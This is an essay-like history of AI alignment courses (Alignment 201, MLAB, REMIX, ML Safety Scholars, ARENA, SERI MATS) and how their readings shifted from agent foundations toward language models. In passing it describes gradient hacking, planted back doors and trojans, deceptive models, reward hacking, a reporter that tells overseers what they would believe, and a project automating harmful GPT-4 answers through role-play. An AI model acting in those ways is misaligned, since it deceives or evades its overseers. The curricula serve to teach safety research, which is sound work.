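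Decision theory had no core text of its own in any of the three versions. The *Embedded Agency* post introduces it as one of four problems, and further reading on it was optional in late 2022. "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, proposes a theory on which an agent considers the logical consequences of its decision as well as the physical ones. A longer paper by Critch shows how programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate reliably in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they have limited computing power and are not exact copies. The paper adapts Löb's theorem, which produces the five-and-ten problem in *Embedded Agency*, to make this cooperation possible.

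The final project was the most demanding route into agent foundations. One suggested project was to work through some of the fixed-point exercises by Garrabrant that MIRI had recommended in 2019. By October 2022, Ngo had also published a follow-on curriculum for participants who wanted to read more. It was at first mainly for independent reading and included agent foundations as an optional track.

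## Agent foundations as an elective: Alignment 201 and the courses that followed

Ngo published the follow-on curriculum, Alignment 201, in October 2022, with the introductory course as the "101". He wanted people who finished Alignment 201 to be able to follow current research discussions. At a minimum, he assumed that readers had completed the introductory readings and taken a course in deep learning and another in reinforcement learning, or had equivalent knowledge. He advised most people who intended to work on alignment to gain much more machine learning experience, through their own engineering or research projects, before reading the full curriculum.

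He set no prerequisites in logic or decision theory. A mathematician taking this route to the agent foundations readings had to learn two branches of machine learning, though the readings make little use of either.

The first five weeks were the same for everyone. For weeks 6 and 7, participants chose one of three tracks: eliciting latent knowledge, agent foundations, or the science of deep learning. They then spent two weeks on a literature review or a project proposal. Ngo planned to run a small pilot and then probably turn the curriculum into a discussion course.

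The reading lists survive in the archived *Alignment 201* from BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that grew out of Effective Altruism Cambridge and now runs the courses. Week 4 includes a paper from December 2022, so the archived lists are slightly later than Ngo's announcement, and some readings may differ from those of October.

### The common weeks

Week 1 had four core readings, which BlueDot Impact lists as 80 minutes of reading. In "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that humanity is on course to lose control of advanced AI and die as a result. Christiano's reply sets out where he agrees and disagrees. The other two readings were an essay on worst-case thinking and one on how far empirical findings generalize. The core readings therefore introduced every participant to MIRI's pessimism but didn't cover its mathematical work.

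Week 2 returned to task decomposition. Week 3, on preventing misgeneralization, had 110 minutes of reading. BlueDot Impact lists papers on adversarial training, which trains a system on inputs chosen to make it fail, and on detecting back doors planted in a network.

Week 4 was on interpretability and had 220 minutes of core reading, twice as much as week 3. Three of the six texts that BlueDot Impact lists are about language models. They cover editing facts in GPT, a circuit in GPT-2 Small, and finding what a model represents as true. Only the first subject had been in the introductory core. The advanced list was therefore closer to current work on language models, as one would expect of a course meant to lead to the research frontier.

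Week 5, "Reasoning about Reasoning", came closest to theory. Two of the four core readings that BlueDot Impact lists are about what trained systems might do internally. One covers whether a network can learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure, and the other covers gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training. A third reading introduces safety research on brain-like AI.

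The fourth, "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", is a mathematical paper by Christiano and two co-authors on how to make sensible estimates of quantities when a proof is out of reach. People often start by treating two quantities X and Y as independent, so that the expected value of XY is the product of their expected values, and revise the estimate when they notice a connection. For example, about one number in 14 near a million is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, about one number in 190 would start a pair of primes two apart. But n + 2 is odd whenever n is odd, and corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about a third. The open problem is to find a general procedure that makes such estimates and accepts good corrections but not bad ones.

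This problem is close to logical uncertainty, one of the topics in MIRI's study guide, but the paper has a different purpose. Its authors hope to use such estimates to explain the behaviour of trained networks. The paper was the only substantial piece of mathematical theory of this sort among the 19 core readings of weeks 1, 3, 4 and 5. Participants who chose another track encountered no embedded agency or decision theory in those weeks. The natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different minds would learn the same high-level concepts, was optional.

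A newcomer asked Ngo why the field paid so little attention to research on human values. Ngo replied that he expected advanced AI to understand human values very well, along with many other concepts. He thought the hard part was selecting precisely which of these concepts would motivate the system. He also doubted that anyone was aiming for provable alignment, except possibly the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If the hard part is selecting what motivates the system, it makes sense to spend most of a course on how to train networks and how to interpret what they have learned.

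### Eliciting latent knowledge

The first elective track was about a problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) starts with a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. In the main example, the planner operates the machinery of a vault, and people want it to protect the diamond inside.

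Suppose under one plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, but to predict such videos accurately, the network may well have to represent the theft and the picture somewhere in its internal state. This information is latent, meaning the network contains it but its output does not show it.

An obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the answers in cases they can judge. Unfortunately, two very different reporters would fit those answers:

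- A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The translator answers from an internal state, and the simulator answers from a predicted video. If people judged every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers throughout the training data, and both would get all of, say, 10,000 examples right. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead people, and in those cases the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. More examples that people judge correctly cannot distinguish the two reporters.

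A solution needs some other reason for training to produce the translator. For instance, developers could penalize reporters for using a lot of computation, which simulating a person seems to require. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tests such ideas by looking for any conceivable case in which they would fail, and this one fails if the predictor's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them takes even more computation. In early 2022 ARC held a competition for better proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

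The problem falls between theory and machine learning. ARC studied it through thought experiments and worst cases, much as agent foundations does, but the subject was trained networks, so the work counts as conceptual argument under the five labels. A participant who skipped agent foundations for this track still did two weeks of theoretical work. The original problem was not specific to language models, although later researchers studied it in them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They could usually recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity, especially in the middle layers.

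### What the agent foundations track offered

The three tracks differed a good deal in length:

| Track | Core readings | Listed time |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | ARC's report; two texts on its competition; "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" | 80 min |
| Agent foundations | *Embedded Agency*; logical induction; infra-Bayesianism; finite factored sets | 170 min |
| Science of deep learning | six texts on scaling, generalization and the inner workings of networks | 170 min |

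*Embedded Agency* appears under the title of the full survey in *Unit 7*, BlueDot Impact's agent foundations reading list. The introductory course assigned only the survey's opening post. Participants studied both logical induction and finite factored sets in *Unit 7*, whereas the introductory course let them choose one.

Infra-Bayesianism was new. It addresses embedded world-models, one of the four problems in *Embedded Agency*. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that might be observed. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set C of probability distributions, which leaves some questions open. The agent values each action by its worst expected result over the set, and picks the action with the highest such value:

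max over actions a of (min over distributions p in C of the expected utility of a under p)

Suppose an agent watching a string of zeros and ones has learned that every second digit is 0 but knows nothing about the others. It can pay 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the next digit is 0. When the pattern covers that digit, the worst case is a profit of 50 cents, so the agent accepts. Otherwise the worst case is a loss of 50 cents, so it declines. The agent can therefore use the pattern without a model of the whole string.

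The science of deep learning track used experiments and theory to study why networks behave as they do. Its subjects included grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. It also covered induction heads, parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in a text.

The agent foundations track had 170 minutes of reading on the subject, about six times as much as the introductory course of late 2022, which supports the view that the elective gave theory more depth. This was still fairly light for two weeks, since interpretability had 220 minutes in a single week. If the week 2 reading is counted as two hours, participants who took the track devoted about a fifth of their core reading time to agent foundations. Participants on other tracks read nothing on it except the related paper in week 5.

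If participants had split equally among the tracks, the average share would have been about 7%, close to the subject's peak in the introductory course in October 2021. The elective format therefore did not necessarily reduce the total time people spent on agent foundations, but it concentrated that time among fewer people. That could be better, because if a hundred people each spend half an hour on a difficult mathematical subject, none of them is likely to become a researcher in it.

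Even so, Ngo's curriculum required interpretability and task decomposition but made agent foundations optional. The elective also depended on the introductory course, since people are unlikely to choose a specialist track in a subject they have never encountered. In late 2022 the opening post of *Embedded Agency* was still a core reading in week 7 of the introductory course, but a few months later it no longer was.

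### The introductory course from 2023

A facilitator's notes, *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, show how week 7 changed in early 2023. The default topic was governance (about 80 minutes), but a group could choose agent foundations (about 100 minutes) instead. The facilitator preferred governance, but the group chose agent foundations. This is only one group, but it shows that groups could actually choose agent foundations and that some beginners wanted to.

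BlueDot Impact's archive supports most of this account. Its *Unit 8* lists the same seven core readings as the notes and the same time, 100 minutes. The course outline numbers governance as unit 7 and agent foundations as unit 8 without calling either the "default", a word that comes only from the notes. This numbering doesn't contradict the facilitator, because the archive also gives separate unit numbers to the three tracks of Alignment 201, which were alternatives for the same two weeks.

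The optional week was the introductory course's most substantial treatment of the subject so far. It included an introduction to AIXI and the course's first core text on decision theory, which was Yudkowsky's account of logical decision theory. This rival to causal decision theory favours cooperation between copies of a program. The other readings were the *Embedded Agency* post, logical induction, causal influence diagrams, a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, and a paper on side effects. The side effects paper proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Breaking a vase would prevent the agent from doing tasks that need it, so the agent has a reason to leave the vase intact.

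Based on the reading times listed in the archive, a group that took this option spent about 14% of its reading time on agent foundations, excluding the introduction to machine learning and the careers unit. That is almost twice the share in October 2021. A group that kept the default spent no reading time on the subject.

Meanwhile, language models had come to make up a larger share of the readings in the weeks that everyone shared. The facilitator's notes list about 40 core readings, not counting optional and advanced texts, and at least 11 of them, or roughly a quarter, are mainly about language models. In late 2022 the share was 14%. Much of the growth was in scalable oversight. One new reading tested whether people could do better on hard questions with help from an unreliable language model. In another, researchers prompted models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which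 splits a problem into parts much as task decomposition does.

In 2024 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum reported that the course had removed all of its agent foundations content. The commenter was thinking of creating a course on conceptual alignment to fill the gap, but considered the decision reasonable. BlueDot Impact's documents are consistent with this report. A session plan that BlueDot Impact linked to its March 2024 course has units on learning from human or AI feedback, scalable oversight, mechanistic interpretability and technical governance, followed by units on careers and projects. None of the units from the third onward is on agent foundations. In an archived version from after 2023, the first two units are "AI and the years ahead", which includes an introduction to large language models, and "What is AI alignment?".

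Eliciting latent knowledge stayed in the curriculum longer. ARC's report appears among the mechanistic interpretability resources in that archived version, next to work on finding what language models represent as true. It fit there easily because it concerns the contents of a trained network, which researchers can look for in existing models. *Embedded Agency* did not fit as easily under another topic.

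BlueDot Impact's current course, *Technical AI Safety*, covers techniques including RLHF and mechanistic interpretability. The opening unit still introduces specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its task but not the intention, and now includes a text on reward hacking by recent frontier models. In the unit on understanding AI, participants read about classifiers that detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity and about auditing language models for hidden objectives.

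University courses differ in how much they focus on language models. Stanford's autumn 2024 AI safety course centred on deep learning more broadly, covering reinforcement learning, computer vision and language processing, with a focus on interpretability, robustness and evaluations. The reading group of MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, focuses much more on language models. Its summer syllabus, *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), covers trends, outer and inner alignment, threat models, control and oversight, interpretability and evaluations, governance, and careers. It has no topic on agent foundations, and now places instrumental convergence under threat models, together with bioterrorism and cyberwarfare. Most of the papers listed for interpretability and evaluations are about language models, including one which finds that a single direction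 in a model's internal activity governs whether it refuses a request.

*Self-study*, an online directory of AI safety curricula, lists a guide to agent foundations as a separate course for people who think that aligning superintelligent systems will require strong theoretical understanding.

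## Courses that taught machine learning first: MLAB and ML Safety Scholars

Alignment 201 assumed that participants already knew deep learning and reinforcement learning. Two programs in 2022 focused mainly on teaching this background. In the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), programmers spent three weeks in Berkeley building neural networks. ML Safety Scholars was an online program in which undergraduates took university courses on machine learning, followed by a new course on safety. Both programs centered on deep learning, and neither taught agent foundations. Language models took up about half of MLAB but only a small part of ML Safety Scholars.

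### The MLAB schedule

Redwood Research, a non-profit that does alignment research on machine-learning systems, ran the first MLAB in January 2022 with Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, designed the curriculum. The two organizations originally planned to invite about 20 people and spend one week on PyTorch (a software library for neural networks), one on building transformers and one on training them. In the end, 28 people took part, and the third week covered a broader range of topics, including reinforcement learning.

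When Redwood Research invited applications for a second round, it described roughly what the first had covered:

| Week | Main work | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a program that draws images, as practice in array programming; ResNet, an image classifier; interpretability techniques on ResNet; optimization algorithms; a simple copy of part of PyTorch | programming graphics chips directly |
| 2 | BERT; GPT-2; fine-tuning both models; interpretability techniques on GPT-2; data-parallel training | |
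| 3 | pipeline parallelism; tensor parallelism; reinforcement learning; reinforcement learning on language models; more transformer interpretability | a day on eliciting latent knowledge |
| 4 | question sessions with alignment researchers | final projects |

Array programming, which applies one operation to a whole grid of numbers at once, came first because a neural network is a long chain of such operations. By the end of week 1, participants had built an image classifier layer by layer and written their own version of backpropagation, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error.

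Participants worked in pairs for about eight hours a day, in addition to lectures and readings. Shlegeris preferred small exercises to reading or replicating whole papers, because people find out within minutes whether a small exercise works. Applicants had to be strong programmers with about a year of university mathematics, including eigenvalues and basic vector calculus. They did not need the logic or set theory in MIRI's old study guide.

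### What participants learned by building GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The smallest version represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and passes these lists through twelve layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and a small ordinary network then processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing numbers instead of replacing them.

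The attention step is the least familiar piece for most programmers. It consists of several units called heads. For the current token, a head computes a vector q, the query. For every token up to and including the current one, it computes a key k and a value v. Each of these tokens then gets a score:

score = (q · k) / √d

Here d is the length of the vectors, which is 64 in the smallest GPT-2, so the head divides by 8. It then takes e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Later tokens get no weight, because they include the word GPT-2 has to predict. BERT, a Google model from 2018, was trained to fill in blanks and can give weight to tokens on both sides. Participants who built both models saw that similar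 code can serve two different tasks.

OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, the numbers the network learned in training, so participants could load them into their own code and compare its predictions with the original model's. If the code is right, the predictions match, apart from rounding. Suppose a pair of participants forgot to divide by 8. The weights would still fit, and the program would run without an error message. But the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, the head would put 99.97% of its weight on the first token, and the predictions would be visibly wrong. Training a network from scratch takes much longer and is a weaker check, because a network with a mistake in it can often still learn something.

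The exercise also teaches participants where each part of the model is in the code. Someone who has written the attention step knows which line holds the weights of a particular head, and can record them or switch the head off and see what changes, as interpretability researchers routinely do. Building the model doesn't teach participants why the trained weights have the values they do or what any particular head is for, so someone can reproduce GPT-2 perfectly and still not know how it picks the right name to end a sentence.

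### How much of MLAB was about language models

Redwood's list does not give the number of days spent on each subject. But each of the first three weeks had five main items and five required days, so one item a day is a reasonable guess. On that basis, six of the 15 days were directly about language models. Four were in week 2, and the two in week 3 covered reinforcement learning for language models and transformer interpretability.

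The three days on parallel training are harder to classify. In data-parallel training, each chip holds a copy of the same network and works on different examples. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, and tensor parallelism splits a single layer among them. These methods work for any large network, though by 2022 people needed them mostly for language models. If these three days count as language model training, the total rises to nine days. Language models made up 40% to 60% of the required program, or roughly 50 to 70 hours of programming.

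Participants in the AGI Safety Fundamentals round that began the same month had about 70 minutes of core reading on language models. An hour of programming is different from an hour of reading, and far fewer people attended MLAB, but newcomers to alignment there were already spending about half of their working time on language models in January 2022.

None of the 15 days was devoted to alignment theory. The only day on a theoretical problem was an optional one on eliciting latent knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's problem of getting a network to report what it represents internally. Participants could also ask visiting researchers questions, and they talked about alignment informally. The bootcamp took place at Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley that people from MIRI and the Alignment Research Center also used, so participants curious about agent foundations could have found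 someone there to ask.

### Shlegeris's case for studying the systems directly

Redwood surveyed participants at the end of the bootcamp. Many found it more useful than they had expected, and several who had worried that they knew too much or too little machine learning were pleasantly surprised. Participants were also surprised that the main curriculum did not cover more alignment.

Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people "might as well just study the systems directly" and apply what they learn to alignment projects later. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought was a good way to learn how the systems work and useful in many kinds of alignment research.

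This is largely right for experimental work. Someone who wants to test whether a network hides information has to load the network, record its internal activity, change its training and debug their code. None of these tasks is specific to alignment, and a person who can't do them will make little progress, even if they have read many arguments about AI risk.

The hiring record partly supports the reply. Redwood hired three of the 28 participants and made an offer to a fourth, who took another job. About two-thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so these four came from the remaining nine or so. Redwood also hired three of the teaching assistants. However, it had used online tests and interviews to choose the participants from many more applicants, and some participants could probably have got the same jobs without the bootcamp. At most, the hires show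 that MLAB suited Redwood's own needs.

The reply is less convincing about how people choose what to work on. A participant could get reinforcement learning to work on a language model without ever asking what happens when people cannot judge the model's answers. In Ngo's course, that question motivated two weeks of reading. Engineering skill makes it easier to answer, but people who have never come across the question are unlikely to look for the answer. Shlegeris's approach therefore works best for people who learn the arguments somewhere else. Many MLAB participants may have done so, since the selection process strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or another cause within effective altruism.

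If alignment research and ordinary machine learning need the same skills, a bootcamp in those skills also prepares people to make AI systems more capable. Shlegeris thought the best curriculum for machine-learning jobs outside Redwood would not be very different from MLAB's. MLAB's link to alignment was therefore mainly its participants' plans. Relying on those plans is reasonable for a bootcamp with a few dozen carefully chosen people, but would be a weak basis for a course open to anyone.

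His reply also concerned only alignment research on machine-learning systems. He did think MLAB would be a good use of time for many people planning to do theoretical alignment research, as long as knowing machine-learning techniques was useful for their work. Such knowledge would plausibly help someone who studies what trained networks might do, but it is harder to see how three weeks of PyTorch would help someone working on logical uncertainty.

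### From MLAB to REMIX

For the second round, in August 2022, Redwood planned around 40 places. It expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically, because its staff had spent much of the time since January researching it and had formed more opinions about it. It also considered adding more mathematics. Redwood later offered the curriculum on request and had no plans for a third round.

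Its next program, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), was about interpretability alone and ran for a month in the winter of 2022–23. In *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022) wrote that they expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Participants would train for a week in the style of MLAB, then do research in small groups, probably on the smallest version of GPT-2.

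One result they were to replicate in the training week was about how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", for which it predicts "Bob". Redwood's researchers had identified the attention heads responsible and what each one did. But when they removed the influence of these heads, the model still did surprisingly well because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate, for reasons the researchers did not know.

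Redwood needed a common way to check explanations of this kind from dozens of beginners, and it had developed an algorithm called causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a network implies that some internal details do not matter for a given behaviour. The algorithm replaces those details with values from other inputs and measures whether the network still behaves the same way. For example, if a head's output is supposed to depend only on which name occurs twice, its output on one sentence should be interchangeable with its output on another sentence that repeats the same name in the same position. If the swap ruins the prediction, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete, but a successful swap does not prove it right.

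All five days of Redwood's planned training week were about transformers and interpretability, compared with two days on transformer interpretability out of 15 in the first MLAB in January. The first day covered software for reading and changing a network's internal values. The next two days covered induction heads in a small language model, the fourth covered a transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, and the fifth covered the Bob and Alice result. In Ngo's late 2022 course, most of the interpretability reading was still about image classifiers.

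REMIX was also closer to alignment than MLAB had been. Nadeau and colleagues hoped that mature interpretability tools could distinguish two systems that behave identically in training, one because it is deceiving people and the other for the right reasons. Shlegeris acknowledged that current research was far from that goal. He called it "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys only where the light is good, because the researchers had picked behaviours they expected to be easy to explain. When they tried to find out how a model chooses between "is" and "was", the choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects. He suspected that most of what language models do is like this.

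He still thought the research was worth doing, and suspected that its value would justify the program. But his reasons for going ahead also included training people and gaining experience with large projects. These are quite good reasons for a newcomer, since someone who spends a month testing explanations of GPT-2 learns how to do experiments, even if the explanations turn out to be unrepresentative.

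### ML Safety Scholars

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022. Like MLAB, it taught machine learning first. TW123, Dan H and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* that much of AI safety research deals with existing machine-learning systems, so people need the fundamentals of machine learning to contribute. They also thought that no university spent several weeks on AI safety.

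The program was fully remote, with a $4,500 stipend and an expected workload of 30 to 40 hours a week. Students spent two weeks on machine learning, with lectures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three on deep learning, mostly with lectures from the University of Michigan. They then spent three weeks on safety, with lectures by Hendrycks. The organizers planned nine weeks, including a final project, but the program took ten.

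Thomas Woodside, who managed ML Safety Scholars, reports that over 450 people applied, just over 100 got in and 63 graduated. Personal, family or health problems were the most common reason for leaving. Some students had assumed the stated hours were exaggerated. The deep-learning weeks were so demanding that, by Woodside's estimate, students spent only about two of the eight teaching weeks on safety instead of the planned three. He recommended dropping the classical machine-learning part to make more room for deep learning, and giving more time to safety.

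The syllabus, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, lists about 22 lectures for the safety part:

| Section | Lectures | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2 | introduction; review of deep learning |
| Hazard analysis | 3 | breaking down risk; accident models; rare extreme events |
| Robustness | 2 | deliberate attacks; unusual conditions |
| Monitoring | 5 | anomaly detection; uncertainty; transparency; trojans; emergent behaviour |
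| Alignment | 3 | honest models; power aversion; machine ethics |
| Systemic safety | 3 | better decision-making; cyberdefence; cooperative AI |
| Existential risk | 4 | the risk in general; possible hazards; safety and capabilities; conclusion |

Robustness research tries to keep a system working under attack or in conditions it did not meet in training. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can change each pixel x by a small amount δ, too small for a person to notice. The attacker looks for the change that does the most damage:

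max over δ with |δ| ≤ ε of the loss on x + δ

The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and ε is the largest change allowed. Adversarial training on the altered images is one defence. Monitoring covers ways for operators to notice problems. For example, a simple anomaly detector flags an image if the highest probability the classifier gives to any category is unusually low. Another lecture covered trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a network by tampering with its training data. Systemic safety is about the world around the system, and includes using AI to make better forecasts or find security holes.

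Alignment was only one of the seven sections, and Hendrycks's version differed from Ngo's. Hendrycks's section covered whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true, how to make systems avoid gaining power, and how to teach them ethics. According to the discussion questions, the assigned text favored aligning systems to factors from normative ethics over aligning them to "human preferences". RLHF, by contrast, starts from people's preferences. In an early 2023 version of the lecture list, *Schedule*, the lecture on power aversion had slides but still no recording.

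The hazard analysis section came from ordinary safety engineering. In the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when holes in several layers of protection line up, so adding a layer helps even if it has holes too. Students also watched a lecture by the engineer Nancy Leveson on STAMP, a framework for finding the causes of an accident throughout a system and its organization instead of in a single chain of events. Neither MIRI's study guide nor Ngo's core readings had included this kind of material.

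The academic emphasis is even clearer in the assigned papers. Students had to summarize eleven papers and name a strength or weakness of most of them. Six are standard machine-learning papers, including those that introduced ResNet, the transformer and BERT. Three are academic papers on interpretability or anomaly detection, and the other two are Hendrycks's own surveys of safety problems and risks. None of the eleven is mainly about RLHF, debate or task decomposition, and none is about embedded agency or decision theory. The lecture on cooperative AI came closest to theory because it covered Nash equilibria and the stag hunt, but these are standard game theory rather than part of MIRI's work on agents that can be copied.

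Students read the classical arguments in week 5, in Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. Bostrom's chapter on instrumental convergence was optional. By late 2022, Ngo had done the opposite, making Bostrom core and Carlsmith optional. Woodside considered readings like Carlsmith's quite important because the machine-learning courses did not give the same foundation. In practice, he thus disagreed with Shlegeris about how much a technical course could leave to informal conversation. But the discussions did not go well. There were too few teaching assistants to lead small groups, and some students kept their cameras off.

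ML Safety Scholars centred on deep learning, and language models had a minor role. The Michigan lectures were mainly about computer vision, and language processing shared week 5 with attention, recurrent networks and reinforcement learning. BERT was the only language model with its own assigned paper, though students also skimmed a paper on how language models improve with scale.

One reader thought the course focused too much on images. The reader, an engineer from the oil and gas industry, reviewed the safety lectures in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* as part of Refine, a program for people developing new approaches to alignment. The reviewer liked the grounding in real safety practice but doubted that techniques such as rotating images to improve a classifier would help to align a far more powerful AI. Woodside agreed that the techniques were specific but replied that they could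 still give insight into what general robustness requires. The reviewer also suspected that a more robust classifier is simply a better classifier, and Woodside answered that robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. His second answer is stronger because it shows that the field studies something other than general capability, while the first leaves open how much of the insight carries over.

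Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. These figures exclude people who dropped out. About 29% of graduates had already done AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, and this had no significant relationship with their grades. That fits the idea that skill in machine learning and knowledge of alignment arguments are largely separate, though the comparison is between only about 18 students and 45 others.

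In the autumn of 2022, Hendrycks's group started an abridged version of the program that kept the safety lectures but no longer taught machine learning. The Center for AI Safety's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* describes it as an eight-week course for students who already knew deep learning. The group did not run the full program again in 2023.

### ARENA

The closest successor to MLAB is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), based in London. Its second round ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) say in *ARENA 2.0* that they combined MLAB's material with a deep-learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton and lessons from their first round. Before the final projects, participants had five days on the basics, eight on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training at scale.

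The transformer chapter took up a third of these 24 days, and the reinforcement learning chapter ended with RLHF. Participants rated the transformer chapter highest, with a median of 9 out of 10 for both intellectual challenge and structure. Reinforcement learning and training at scale scored 5 or 6 for structure. Three of the four final projects that McDougall and O'Rourke describe were about language models, including one that automated getting harmful answers from GPT-4 by having it play a character. The fourth studied a network that solves mazes.

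McDougall and O'Rourke had wanted participants to form their own views about different approaches to alignment, and they concluded that mechanistic interpretability had taken up too much time for that. They saw good reasons for its popularity, since experiments give quick feedback and beginners need little prior knowledge or computing power. But they also thought it attracted so many new researchers partly because programs like theirs produced so much teaching material on it. They planned to add scalable oversight and adversarial training, and to schedule discussions of badly specified rewards and of Christiano's amplification for the days when participants were implementing RLHF. This would partly provide what MLAB participants had missed, because participants would learn the argument for a technique while building it.

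Transformers remain the first required subject. ARENA's seventh round, in January and February 2026, began with an optional week on neural network fundamentals and then moved to transformers and mechanistic interpretability. The ninth round, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, also has an optional first week on the fundamentals. Some earlier participants have become engineers at safety organizations such as Apollo Research and METR, and others have joined MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with research mentors.

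## The mentor line-up of SERI MATS, 2021 to 2023

MATS began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It admitted people who already knew the basics of alignment, often from AGI Safety Fundamentals, and had them work on an established researcher's agenda. From 2022, scholars trained online for some weeks and then spent about two months doing research in Berkeley.

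"Theory" had a broad meaning in the program's name. When a reader asked about it in December 2021, one of the organizers said they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles, as opposed to running experiments. That includes agent foundations, but also many arguments about what trained networks might do. By the summer of 2023 the name had become ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, which better suits a program with many experimental mentors.

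### Why the comparison counts mentors

The program's core readings would give a poor picture of MATS. In June 2023, scholars were supposed to discuss Alignment 201 in four meetings. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that about a quarter attended none of the meetings and only about 15% attended all four. Many mentors had assigned their own reading, and some told their scholars to give Alignment 201 a low priority. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the next cohort discussed AI strategy instead.

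Mentors had a great deal of influence over the program. The organizers regarded mentors' time as the main constraint, and they let each mentor write selection questions and choose among the applicants. For the summer of 2023, 461 people applied and 69 entered the training phase, and mentors' acceptance rates ranged from zero to 31%. At the end, 61% of scholars said at least half the value of the program came from their mentor.

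A mentor's agenda only roughly indicates what their scholars worked on. About a quarter of scholars had complete control over their research direction, another quarter took an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between. Some changed streams during the program. In 2023, one mentor accepted no scholars because no application met their standards.

| Cohort | Mentors announced | Mentors in the final count | Scholars |
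|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 (trial) | 1 | 1 | roughly 10–15 |
| Summer 2022 | 6 | 7 | 31 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 17 | 17 | 58 |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

The trial figure is estimated from the number of posts the organizers expected, assuming one per participant. The final mentors sometimes differed from those announced, even when the totals match.

### The trial under Evan Hubinger

In the autumn of 2021, the organizers asked facilitators of the Cambridge course to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those they chose for a six-week trial of ten hours a week. Hubinger, then at MIRI, was the only mentor. The scholars worked through his reading list, then each rewrote and expanded an existing piece of research from his selection, usually a post from the AI Alignment Forum. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research on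 a list of open problems he had written.

The organizers published the rewritten posts in December. Their subjects included:

- gradient hacking, later a subject of Alignment 201;
- inaccessible information, which a model may have but people cannot check, an earlier version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge;
- auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the inputs it will receive later, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes;
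- the speed prior, a preference for fast computations, as a possible safeguard against deceptive models;
- strategy-stealing, the assumption that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence;
- the natural abstraction hypothesis, about concepts that different minds would share;
- what alignment researchers might learn from neuroscience and natural selection.

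Most of these are conceptual arguments about trained systems. They are theory in the organizers' sense, but they have little to do with decision theory or the other problems in *Embedded Agency*, and none is specific to language models. The trial therefore didn't teach agent foundations, but it was still very different from MLAB, which began a few weeks later.

### The two line-ups of 2022

For the summer of 2022, the organizers announced six mentors. Hubinger returned. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studied agency in general. Stuart Armstrong had co-founded Aligned AI, a company working on how AI systems should extend human concepts and values to new situations. The other three worked closer to existing systems: Beth Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, Alex Gray at OpenAI, and Leo Gao at EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open language models.

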